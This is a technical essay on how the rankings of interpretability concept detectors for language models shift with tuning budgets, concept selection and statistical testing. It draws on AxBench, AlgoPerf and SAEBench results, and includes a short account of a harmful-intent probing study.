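A randomly drawn setting scores vᵢ or less with probability i/B, so all n draws do with probability (i/B)ⁿ. Subtracting ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ gives the probability that vᵢ is the best of the n, which is its weight in the estimate. With ten settings and two draws, the highest score gets a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and the lowest gets 0.1² = 0.01. With one draw, the estimate is the average of all the scores.

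The formula lets a draw repeat an earlier setting, which wastes a try. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this makes the estimate too low on average whenever n is above one and the scores vary. Their unbiased version draws without repeats, replacing (i/B)ⁿ with C(i, n)/C(B, n), where C(i, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from i. In the same example, the highest score now gets a weight of 0.20 and the lowest gets zero.

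Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared the two formulas and a third in simulations, and found that estimates from the corrected, unbiased formula varied most from search to search. They then ran a CNN and a simpler classifier with 100 settings each, and repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of those results at random. Using the unbiased formula led to choosing the weaker model more often than using either of the other two. They recommend the 2019 formula, which had the lowest average squared error.

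Their test of wrong conclusions used n = B, the end of the curve, where the unbiased formula just returns the highest score observed. A researcher can avoid most of the disagreement by running many more settings than the largest budget on the curve. This also makes error bars more reliable. When Tang and colleagues simulated searches of 50 settings and computed 95% intervals by resampling the scores, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

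### Ten configurations of one dictionary method

A method tested on AxBench shows how a curve can change a ranking. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) builds a dictionary by clustering activations instead of training an autoencoder. The method centres each activation and scales it to length one, then finds the nearest stored activation, called an exemplar. If the distance between them is within a threshold, the new activation joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. The threshold is a low percentile, p, of the distances between sampled activations, so a smaller p gives more regions.

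Rumbelow detects concepts with the SAE-A rule. A text's score for a region is the highest cosine similarity between any token in the text and either the region's exemplar or the average of the region's members. For each concept, the region with the best AUROC on the 144 training texts becomes the detector. The table gives the average test AUROC of these detectors over 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

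| Percentile p | Regions | Region average | Exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

Rumbelow reports that the best configuration scored 0.937, the highest of any unsupervised method at this site and above the 0.911 that AxBench gives for SAE-A. A user who could try only one of the ten configurations, picked at random, would score 0.891 on average and would do better with SAE-A.

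| Tries | 2019 formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.920 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.937 |

The methods are level after two tries, and Exemplar Partitioning leads from the third. With the 2019 formula, it passes the AxBench prompt (0.921) on the fourth try and the bag of words (0.931) on the eighth. With the unbiased formula, it passes them on the third and sixth. It never reaches DiffMean or the probe, which both score 0.946 at this site, so they rank above it however many tries it gets.

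The curve also depends on which settings are searched. With only the five region averages, the expected score after one try is 0.918, already above SAE-A. With only the five exemplars, the unbiased formula gives 0.904 after four tries, and the search passes SAE-A only after trying all five. Someone who already knew that averages work better would therefore appear to need almost no tuning.

These numbers illustrate the method but are not enough to rank the detectors. The formula is meant for validation scores, but Rumbelow's are test scores, so the best of them is inflated, though probably only slightly because each score averages 500 concepts. A "random try" here means a random cell in the grid of configurations. The SAE-A figure is quoted from AxBench and covers a single dictionary, and a fair curve would need SAE-A results for dictionaries of several widths and sparsities. Rumbelow also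 describes the test data as 36 positives and 36 negatives per concept, without the few hard negatives in AxBench. If the scores do leave those out, they are a little too high for comparison with the quoted baseline.

A "try" isn't a uniform unit of effort even here. Each one includes a search over hundreds or thousands of regions using the training labels, and two configurations share each dictionary. Building a dictionary also took roughly a thousandth of the text used to train a comparable SAE. If effort were measured in tokens processed, all ten Exemplar Partitioning configurations together would take well under 1% as much as the one SAE.

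### How AlgoPerf fixes the tuning

AlgoPerf, a benchmark of neural network training algorithms, includes rules for tuning. It ranks algorithms by how quickly they bring several different networks to a target score on fixed hardware, and it has two separate leaderboards.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first competition's rules for external tuning and self-tuning. Under external tuning, each entrant submitted one search space for all tasks. The organisers drew five settings from it, ran them, and kept the fastest run that reached the target. They repeated this five times and took the median. Under self-tuning, entries got no outside help. They could use fixed settings or search during the run, but search time counted toward their runtime. As *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) explains, tuning then helps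 only if it saves more time than it takes. Self-tuning entries had a runtime limit three times as long as that for external tuning.

The tuning rules affect the ranking. The self-tuning winner would have ranked eighth under external tuning. On the seven tasks that both completed, the external-tuning winner was about 24% faster, but it had a choice of five settings on each task.

A method with fixed settings may still have been tuned beforehand. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report a newer self-tuning contest in which each of 13 entries had to use one configuration for nine tasks, with 1.5 times the external-tuning runtime. The second-placed entry was nominally a new algorithm, but its settings made it effectively the same as the standard algorithm AdamW, and they describe it as a very well-tuned AdamW.

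Detection rankings could use this arrangement too. AxBench falls between the two leaderboards because Wu and colleagues chose one configuration per model on ten concepts and then applied it to 500.

### A protocol for detectors

A workable version of equal tuning for detectors has six steps:

1. Write down each method's search space, including the candidate layers, before scoring anything.
2. Draw the same number of settings at random from each space.
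3. Score every draw on the same validation texts, with concepts that the final test doesn't use.
4. Plot the expected best score against the number of tries, and again against compute or money.
5. Run each method's best setting once on the test data.
6. List separately what each method cost before the comparison began.

Researchers can choose the number of random draws from the chance of finding a good setting. If 5% of a method's possible settings are good, 59 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. If a method has fewer than 59 distinct settings, researchers can try them all. For a dictionary method, one draw can consist of a published dictionary, a feature count, a selection rule and a pooling rule, so most draws need no new training run.

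Prompts need a little more preparation, because a researcher needs a list of wordings before drawing one at random. A language model could write 100 versions of the question from a fixed instruction, and the researcher could combine these with several answer scales and sets of examples, then draw from the combinations. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written when Wu and colleagues used it, so a rating that takes about 350 tokens in and 80 out costs about $0.0001. Testing 59 prompts on 144 texts for each of 40 validation concepts would take about 340,000 ratings and cost about $34. At least with a small judge model, cost is therefore no reason to tune the prompt less than the probe.

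Equal trials still don't mean equal effort. Dodge and colleagues point out that giving two models the same number of trials doesn't make the comparison fair if their search spaces differ, because past experience has already narrowed the space for popular methods. The region averages above are an example. Publishing the search spaces at least shows readers how much each method has benefited from that experience.

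A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can also support a conclusion when the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning that method more wouldn't normally overturn the result. The exception is when the validation set is very small, since a longer search can then pick a setting that does well on it by chance and worse on the test set. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the method or the budget.

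Effort spent before the comparison should be reported separately, because it doesn't grow with the number of concepts. One training run produces a dictionary that can serve thousands of concepts, and a user can download a published one for free. How much a dictionary saves depends on how the labels it replaces are made. At Wu and colleagues' price, synthetic training texts for 16,000 concepts cost about $128, so a dictionary that replaced them all would save very little. If people did the labelling at 2.4 hours per concept, it would save 1,200 hours on the first 500 concepts. Only the plain SAE saves this effort, because SAE-A uses the same labels as a probe.

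### Credit for needing no tuning

A good argument against equal budgets is that giving every method the same large budget hides the advantage of those that work at their first setting. Someone using a ready-made detector may have no validation data and no time for 59 trials, so such a method is better for them than one that wins after a long search. A method that needs no tuning can also use all the labelled texts to compute the detector, instead of setting some aside to choose settings.

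Plotting score against tuning budget gives credit to a method that works well without tuning. DiffMean, used exactly as in AxBench, is a flat line at 0.946 for layer 20 of the 2B model, above the whole Exemplar Partitioning curve. A method that starts lower and passes DiffMean only after 30 tries would be better for a company that monitors one concept across millions of conversations, but not for a researcher who has one afternoon.

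It is hard to tell a method that needs no tuning from one that was tuned earlier. DiffMean's usual settings come from earlier work, and AlgoPerf's organisers tuned even their self-tuning baseline for its leaderboard. A fair test of fixed settings therefore uses models and concepts that were not used to choose those settings.

A method that was tested without tuning might still benefit from it. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, adjusting λ greatly improved on the mean difference, so a test with fixed settings can rank the mean difference low on a concept where a tuned version would do well.

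## How does the choice of concepts change the order?

Most studies score each method by its average over all the concepts tested, so the ranking reflects that particular mix. A different mix can change the order, even if every detector keeps the same layer and settings.

Suppose that a benchmark contains two types of concept. Word-level concepts, such as mentions of Paris, nearly always come with particular words. Abstract concepts, such as sarcasm, can appear in almost any words. Method A has an average AUROC of 0.96 on the word-level concepts and 0.80 on the abstract ones, and method B has 0.90 and 0.88. If a share p of the concepts is word-level, the overall averages are

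A: 0.80 + 0.16p

B: 0.88 + 0.02p

A leads only if 0.14p is greater than 0.08, which means that more than 57% of the concepts must be word-level.

| Word-level share | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.848 | 0.886 |
| 50% | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| 57% | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 80% | 0.928 | 0.896 |

A significance test doesn't protect against this. With 500 concepts, 400 of them word-level, A leads by 0.032. If the gap between the methods also varies among concepts of the same type, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lead is more than nine times its standard error of about 0.0034. The test shows that A would almost certainly lead again on another 500 concepts from the same source, but someone who monitors mostly abstract concepts should still choose B.

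The best method also differs between concepts in real comparisons. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, found that one detector worked best for deception and high-stakes situations and another for sycophancy.

### Where the AxBench concepts come from

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dictionary features with automatic descriptions. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on the activations of its Gemma-2 models. Language models, mostly GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions. In November 2024, Wu and colleagues copied up to 16,000 descriptions per dictionary and drew the concepts for each site from them. Gemma Scope also includes dictionaries for the larger Gemma-2-27B, but they could not test that model because nobody had published a list of descriptions for those dictionaries.

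AxBench samples from the features of particular dictionaries and counts each sampled feature once. The dictionary for the 9B model has about 131,000 features, so at most one in eight could be sampled. The procedure does not favour concepts that a person might want to detect, so a feature for roots in mathematics counts as much as a feature for threats would.

### Why the list both helps and hurts dictionary features

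The list contains only concepts for which the dictionary supposedly has a feature. A researcher can train a probe for any concept with labelled texts, but a dictionary has a feature for a concept only if training happened to produce one. On a list from another source, some concepts would have no close match. Suppose 40% of a user's concepts had no close match, and the nearest features averaged 0.70 on them. If SAE-A kept its AxBench average of 0.917 on the rest, its overall average would fall to 0.83.

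Wrong descriptions have the opposite effect. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detects whether a place is in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In AxBench, the positive texts for this feature would be about researchers, so the plain SAE would probably score badly even though the feature detects Italian places well. A probe would do well, because its training texts would be about researchers too.

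If a correctly described feature scores 0.917, like SAE-A, and a wrongly described one scores 0.5, then roughly 53% of descriptions, or (0.917 − 0.695)/(0.917 − 0.5), would have to be wrong to explain the plain SAE's low average of 0.695. The same calculation gives 38% at layer 20 of the 2B model and 69% at layer 20 of the 9B model. These shares seem too high for every error to be as complete as the Italian one. Many descriptions may be only partly wrong, and some features may miss examples of the concept that their description correctly names.

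The biases don't balance for SAE-A. It chooses its feature from labelled texts, so a wrong description harms it much less, but it still benefits when the dictionary covers the concepts. It trails DiffMean by 0.025, and this gap would probably grow on a list of concepts from another source.

### Shallow concepts and the genre shortcut

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are skewed towards single words rather than abstract ideas, and suggest repeating the comparison once better labelling methods exist. Shallow concepts are easier for a bag of words, which only has to match vocabulary, and for a prompt, because the judge has little to interpret when a description refers to a word or phrase. A list with more abstract concepts could lower both scores, but by different amounts, because a strong language model can often recognise sarcasm, for example, that a bag of words would miss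 because it contains no typical words.

AxBench's pairing of texts gives detectors another shortcut for some concepts. GPT-4o-mini first assigned each concept to one of three genres: text, code or maths. The positive texts answer instructions from that genre, but the instructions behind the ordinary negatives are 70% text, 15% code and 15% maths for every concept. For a code concept, a detector that recognises only the genre ranks each positive above the 85% of negatives that aren't code and ties with the other 15%, so its AUROC is 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925. For a text concept, it ranks each positive above 30% of the negatives and ties with the other 70%, so its AUROC is 0.65. Hard negatives would change these figures slightly.

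A detector could therefore reach 0.925 on a code concept without detecting the concept. At the two layers of the 2B model, between a fifth and a quarter of the 500 concepts are about code. Methods that learn from the training texts, such as DiffMean, the probe and the bag of words, can learn this shortcut because the training negatives have the same mix of genres. The prompt can't, because the judge is given only the concept's description and the text. Drawing each concept's negatives from its own genre would remove the shortcut and might bring the prompt closer to the methods ranked above it.

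### Can automatic scores remove the bad descriptions?

One remedy for wrong descriptions is to score each one and keep the best. Researchers already have a method for this called automatic interpretation scoring. One language model describes a feature, then a second model uses only that description to predict which texts activate the feature. The score measures how accurate these predictions are.

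van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether such scores are stable. They used dictionaries for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scoring metrics. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. They then compared the resulting variation with the variation between different dictionary designs.

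The choices in the scoring procedure together accounted for more variance than the dictionary design did, for every metric and both models. In one metric, the second model predicts the feature's activation on each token. On Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in that metric, and the design accounted for less than 7%. The design's largest share across all metrics and both models was 11%, in a case where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

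In the metric closest to concept detection, the second model judges whether a whole text activates the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the metric's stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. This share was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B when they redrew the examples, but 0.82 and 0.93 when they only paraphrased the descriptions.

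The averages don't show this instability. Across four text collections, the mean score on this metric for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while individual features changed rank. The ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which is 0.4 shared features on average when there are 250 features. A benchmark that kept only the best-scoring descriptions would therefore depend largely on which examples the scorer saw.

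This doesn't show that AxBench's descriptions would come out differently on a second attempt. The descriptions that van der Ben and colleagues collected stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot, so a description could be reproducible and still wrong. The intraclass correlation can also be low because the features are about equally good, which leaves few lasting differences to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model, one layer per language model and 100 to 267 features per condition, and they call their variance estimates approximate. Still, their results are a good reason to have people check a random sample of descriptions before relying on automatic filtering.

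### Collecting datasets that already exist

Kantamneni and colleagues took their concepts from 113 existing datasets instead of feature descriptions. They explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they wanted to avoid a "street-lighting" effect, in which researchers study only what is easy to study, so they included tasks they expected to be difficult, such as logical entailment between sentences. They did not use a dictionary to choose the datasets, so no method is guaranteed a matching feature.

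Existing datasets can test something other than their names suggest, so a detector can score well by exploiting accidental differences between the classes without detecting the named concept. One dataset asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single dictionary feature separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82, but it activates mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop, and the human ones more often end in a space. Another dataset asks whether a headline appeared during Barack Obama's presidency, and the best single feature (AUROC 0.782) is described as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations".

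Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. Methods trained on the original labels had about the same accuracy on the corrected ones. On the disputed sentences, however, one dictionary feature beat a probe on 128 features, which beat ordinary logistic regression. This result is less favourable to dictionary features than it looks, because a detector can be right about a disputed sentence only by contradicting its original label, so the comparison favours whichever method fitted those labels least closely.

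The large set does show that a single dataset can mislead. Bricken and colleagues' result in favour of SAEs came from one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that it may be among the 2.2% on which SAE probes won in their own last-token comparison, but they couldn't check because they didn't have the data.

A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that even an ideal dictionary might lose on these tasks, because the model may not represent some of the concepts, possibly including logical entailment, as directions. Other concepts may combine too many simpler ones for a probe on a few features to capture. Someone from the project replied that the results matter little to people who want dictionaries only for discovering unknown features, but that a dictionary which faithfully captures the model's own concepts, rather than the ones people want, is much less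 useful for practical tasks. This reply is convincing for a ranking of detectors, because a user who needs to detect entailment needs a method that can detect it, whatever the reason a dictionary fails.

### A test with one concept: harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared detectors on a single concept, whether the user is asking for help with something harmful. Some prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusal. The researchers chose this task because people care about it and because they thought dictionary features might have an advantage. A probe on a few meaningful features seemed less likely to learn accidental patterns, so it might work better on new kinds of prompt.

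The experiment used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The task was made harder by adding jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and by making other harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contains. The final test used different source datasets and different jailbreaks. There were 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the final test.

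An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on a single dictionary feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did well on similar ones, but they were distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new kinds. Smith and colleagues then finetuned the dictionaries on chat data, which closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

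They also trained ordinary probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts. On the new kinds, the share of wrongly ordered pairs would rise from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The reconstruction seems to lose information that the probe needs when the prompts change.

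Harmful intent is a poor concept for ranking good methods, because the ordinary probe already scores 0.999 and another method could beat it by at most 0.001. Testing on harmful intent can still identify methods that fail.

### Was harmful intent a fair test?

Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, and that it may depend on the values of whoever labels the prompts. They thought it would be surprising for a linear probe to transfer so well if the concept depended on the labelers' values. They also considered that the dictionary might lack the right features, or might represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were partly true.

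Sam Marks, who had worked on dictionary features himself, argued that the experiment tested a different claim, that classifiers transfer better when they depend on only a few concepts. Even if a dictionary split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he wrote, a probe on a few of its features might not transfer better than an ordinary probe. He thought the negative result was valuable but showed a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw no strong reason to expect it to help.

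One of the post's authors replied that the team had changed direction because of several failed applications and known defects of dictionaries, as well as this experiment. The author also defended the choice of concept, arguing that dictionary features should help with tasks people care about, and that harmful intent is one of them. A small deficit would have been acceptable, in the author's view, but a large one suggested that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts.

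Marks described a fair test as one in which a person reads the feature descriptions and excludes features that reflect accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues had done something similar. Using their dictionary, they found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, so they removed this and similar differences from the data, which helped the ordinary probe as well as the dictionary features. But Marks meant cases where nobody can collect data that separates the accidental pattern from the real concept. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much work into the data as into interpretability.

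A further objection from a reader was that the experiment starts with a human concept and looks for it inside the model. The model might use a slightly different concept, correlated at 0.98 with the human one, and the dictionary might have found that concept instead. The reader suggested testing detectors on the model's future behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Using this different set of concepts could change the order of the methods.

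The disagreement is mostly about what the result implies for dictionaries as a research tool. An ordinary probe is clearly the better choice for detecting harmful prompts with this model and these datasets. But results for one concept can't show how often the ranking would be the same for other concepts.

### Concepts that disappear before the average

Researchers often remove concepts from their lists, sometimes for good reasons. Kantamneni and colleagues number their 113 datasets from 5 to 163 because they had collected some for other purposes and discarded others. Van der Ben and colleagues lost 51% of their Apertus-8B features by requiring exactly ten activating examples per feature. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only their best matches between features and topic tags.

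Removing concepts changes a ranking when the reason for removing them is related to one method's score. Suppose that methods A and B have the same average AUROC, that each method's AUROC varies between concepts with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that their scores have a correlation of 0.5. If a researcher looks at the results and drops the 10% of concepts on which A scores lowest, perhaps because they seem badly defined, A's average rises by about 0.016 and B's by about 0.008. A now leads by about 0.008, twice the gap between DiffMean and ReFT-r1 in AxBench.

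Looking for badly defined concepts only where method A does badly is a mistake, even if the concepts found there are badly defined, because method B's worst concepts may include just as many. In a fair check, someone who hasn't seen the scores applies a written rule to every concept. If a problem appears only after scoring, the researcher can report the ranking with and without the affected concepts.

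Selecting the concepts on which a method wins causes a similar error. Kantamneni and Engels write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. When they chose the method for each dataset by its validation score instead of its test score, they couldn't reliably tell which method was better and concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

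### Sampling concepts by type

A better concept set starts with a stated population, such as the topics in a company's usage policy or the subjects of a large collection of posts. No method under comparison should supply the whole list. A researcher who uses dictionary features as one source can add concepts from people and existing datasets, and report the results for each source separately.

The next step is to divide the population into strata, which are groups of similar concepts, and to draw concepts at random from each. Three properties seem especially likely to affect the order:

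| Property | How to assign it before the comparison |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | AUROC of a word-count classifier, cross-validated on the training texts; a high score marks a word-level concept |
| Frequency | Share of texts in a large ordinary collection that contain the concept |
| Safety relevance | Whether the concept appears on a written list of behaviours to monitor |

The measure of abstractness needs no human judgement, but a bag of words can't be compared fairly with other methods within these strata, because its own score defines them. Having two people rate each concept from written definitions would avoid this problem but take more work.

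Frequency matters partly because a plain average gives rare and common concepts the same weight. Smith and colleagues describe the same problem for the interpretability of dictionaries. A dictionary might have 15,000 features that each activate on one rare pair of words and 1,000 meaningless features that are active almost everywhere. By a plain average, 94% of its features would count as interpretable, although most of the features active on a typical text would mean nothing. In their experiments, plain averages showed no clear pattern among dictionary designs. When they weighted each feature by how often it activates, a design that suppresses constantly active features tended to beat the standard version.

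Rarity also affects how useful a detector is, because it has many more chances to raise a false alarm when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positives that the detector finds. The order of the methods stayed broadly the same, although LAT and PCA fell substantially. Every concept was equally rare in this test, so it can't show whether the best method differs between rare and common concepts.

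Three levels of abstractness, two of frequency and two of safety relevance make 12 strata. With 40 concepts in each, the study needs 480 concepts, about as many as AxBench uses at one site. If the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.05 across the concepts in a stratum, its average there has a standard error of 0.008, which is small enough to detect a lead of 0.02 but not one of 0.005. If two methods are equally good everywhere, the chance that at least one of 12 independent tests at the 5% level shows a difference is still 46%. A lead that appears in only one stratum therefore needs confirmation on new concepts of the same type.

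The overall average is the sum of the stratum averages, each weighted by the stratum's share of the population. Sampling equally from strata of unequal size can also make this average more precise. In the example with methods A and B, a simple random sample of 500 concepts from a population that is 80% word-level includes only about 100 abstract concepts, and the lead has a standard error of 0.0034. With 250 concepts of each type and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the standard error falls to 0.0026, and the estimate for abstract concepts uses two and a half times as many of them. A reader with different needs can apply other weights to the same stratum scores. For someone whose concepts are 30% word-level, method B leads by 0.038.

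## How should a ranking be tested and reported?

A researcher can choose the layer, settings and concepts carefully and still get the order of two close methods wrong by chance. Using another 500 concepts from the same source, or a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), would change the averages slightly. Statistical tests show how much of a lead could be due to chance, but not whether it would hold with a different layer, tuning budget or type of concept, so a researcher also has to repeat the comparison under other reasonable choices.

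### Comparing methods concept by concept

Suppose method A's average AUROC is 0.004 higher than method B's on the same 500 concepts, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 across concepts. An unpaired test treats the two sets of scores as if they came from separate lists of concepts. The standard error of the gap is then 0.08 × √(2/500), or about 0.0051, so the lead is only 0.8 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

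A paired test subtracts B's score from A's on each concept and tests whether the average difference is above zero. A concept that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels. If the two methods' scores have correlation ρ, the standard error is

SE = 0.08 × √(2(1 − ρ)/500).

| Correlation between the methods' scores | Standard error of the gap | Lead of 0.004 in standard errors |
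|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as unpaired) | 0.0051 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.0036 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.0016 | 2.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.0007 | 5.6 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the lead is clearly larger than chance would usually produce. An unpaired test would need 5,000 concepts per method to be as precise.

The formula assumes that errors on different concepts are independent, which is doubtful when all concepts share the same negative texts, as in AxBench. If a few of those texts score high with one method, that method scores slightly lower on many concepts, and adding concepts doesn't average this error away. In the example, a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.002 would raise the standard error from 0.0016 to 0.0026 and shrink the lead to 1.6 standard errors. Giving each concept its own negatives avoids this problem.

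### "No significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 in a paired t-test. This could mean that the three methods are equally good, or that one is better but the data were too noisy to show it.

A researcher can use the published averages to estimate roughly how uncertain the gap between two methods is. This involves computing the gap at each of the four sites and putting a 95% interval around the average gap. The interval is the average ± 3.18 × s/√4, where s is the standard deviation of the four gaps.

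| Comparison | Average lead over the four sites | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean over the probe | 0.002 | −0.026 to 0.031 |
| DiffMean over ReFT-r1 | 0.004 | −0.047 to 0.056 |
| DiffMean over the prompt | 0.014 | −0.027 to 0.055 |
| DiffMean over SAE-A | 0.026 | 0.011 to 0.041 |

At a new site, ReFT-r1 could plausibly be better than DiffMean on average by more than 0.04, or worse by more than 0.05. Only DiffMean's lead over SAE-A is clearly above zero, because it is similar at every site. These intervals are only approximate, since they come from four sites in two related models. A test over concepts would give narrower intervals, but it would measure whether the order holds for new concepts at the same four sites rather than at new sites.

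To show that two methods are about equal, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the scores, the researcher sets a margin, the largest gap that wouldn't matter in practice. The next step is to compute a 90% interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the methods are equivalent to within that margin, with a 5% risk of error. The cases below use a margin of 0.01.

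| Lead | Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0016 | 0.001 to 0.007 | yes | yes |
| 0.001 | 0.0016 | −0.002 to 0.004 | not shown | yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0016 | 0.012 to 0.018 | yes | no |
| 0.004 | 0.0051 | −0.004 to 0.012 | not shown | not shown |

The top row shows the earlier paired example, where method A is better than B, but by too little to matter under this margin. The bottom row shows the same lead without pairing, and we can't tell from those data whether A is better or whether the difference is large enough to matter.

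The equivalence margin should depend on how people will use the detector. At an AUROC of 0.94, a detector puts 6 in 100 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, and a gain of 0.01 reduces this to 5. Someone who monitors millions of conversations may care about even smaller gains. If two methods are truly equal and their correlation is 0.9, a study with a margin of 0.005 needs about 440 concepts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

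Across the four AxBench sites, DiffMean and the probe count as equivalent under the same procedure only if the equivalence margin is at least about 0.023. For DiffMean and ReFT-r1, the margin must be at least about 0.04. Both margins are larger than the 0.013 gap between the first and fourth methods in the table.

### Giving each method an interval of ranks

A table with twelve methods has 66 pairs, and testing each pair separately is hard to read. The bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by resampling the data, can instead give each method a range of ranks:

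1. Draw 500 concepts at random from the 500 tested, allowing repeats, and keep every method's score on each drawn concept.
2. Average each method's scores over the drawn concepts and rank the methods.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. For each method, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks.

Keeping all the scores for a drawn concept together preserves the pairing. For example, suppose four methods had the same averages as DiffMean, the probe, ReFT-r1 and the prompt on one shared list of 500 concepts, with a spread of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.9 as before.

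| Average AUROC | Rank in the table | 95% interval of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.942 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 0.940 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 0.938 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.929 | 4 | 4 |

The top method would come first in about 89% of the resamples. The fourth would nearly always stay fourth.

Resampling concepts can't show whether the order of methods would change at new layers or in new models. That requires resampling sites. In random draws of four AxBench sites with replacement, DiffMean has a higher average than ReFT-r1 in 67% of the possible draws. Nearly all the other draws leave out layer 31 of the 9B model, so the order of these two methods depends mostly on whether that site is included.

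### What happens when the same test runs twice

Evaluations also contain random steps, such as sampling texts and initializing a probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured how much these steps change scores in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues' suite for comparing sparse autoencoders. Chanin ran six of its evaluations five times each on one published dictionary with about 65,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs is measurement noise. The pattern of noise was similar on three more dictionaries, including ones for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

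Two of the evaluations are close to concept detection. Sparse probing trains a classifier on k dictionary features on 5 datasets. A newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues and sets the classifier's penalty by cross-validation. Both report accuracy here.

| Evaluation | Average score | Standard deviation over five runs | Smallest reliable gap between two single runs |
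|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

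The last column is about 3.93 times the standard deviation s. The gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2, which is multiplied by 2.78 because s is estimated from only five runs. Averaging three runs of each dictionary lowers the threshold to about 2.3s under Chanin's formula. Chanin gives a rounded figure of 1.6s, which would be right only if s were known exactly.

These thresholds assume that the two dictionaries get independent random draws. Using the same draws for both should cancel part of the noise, as pairing concepts does. The thresholds also leave out differences between training runs of the same kind of dictionary.

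#### Two measures that failed

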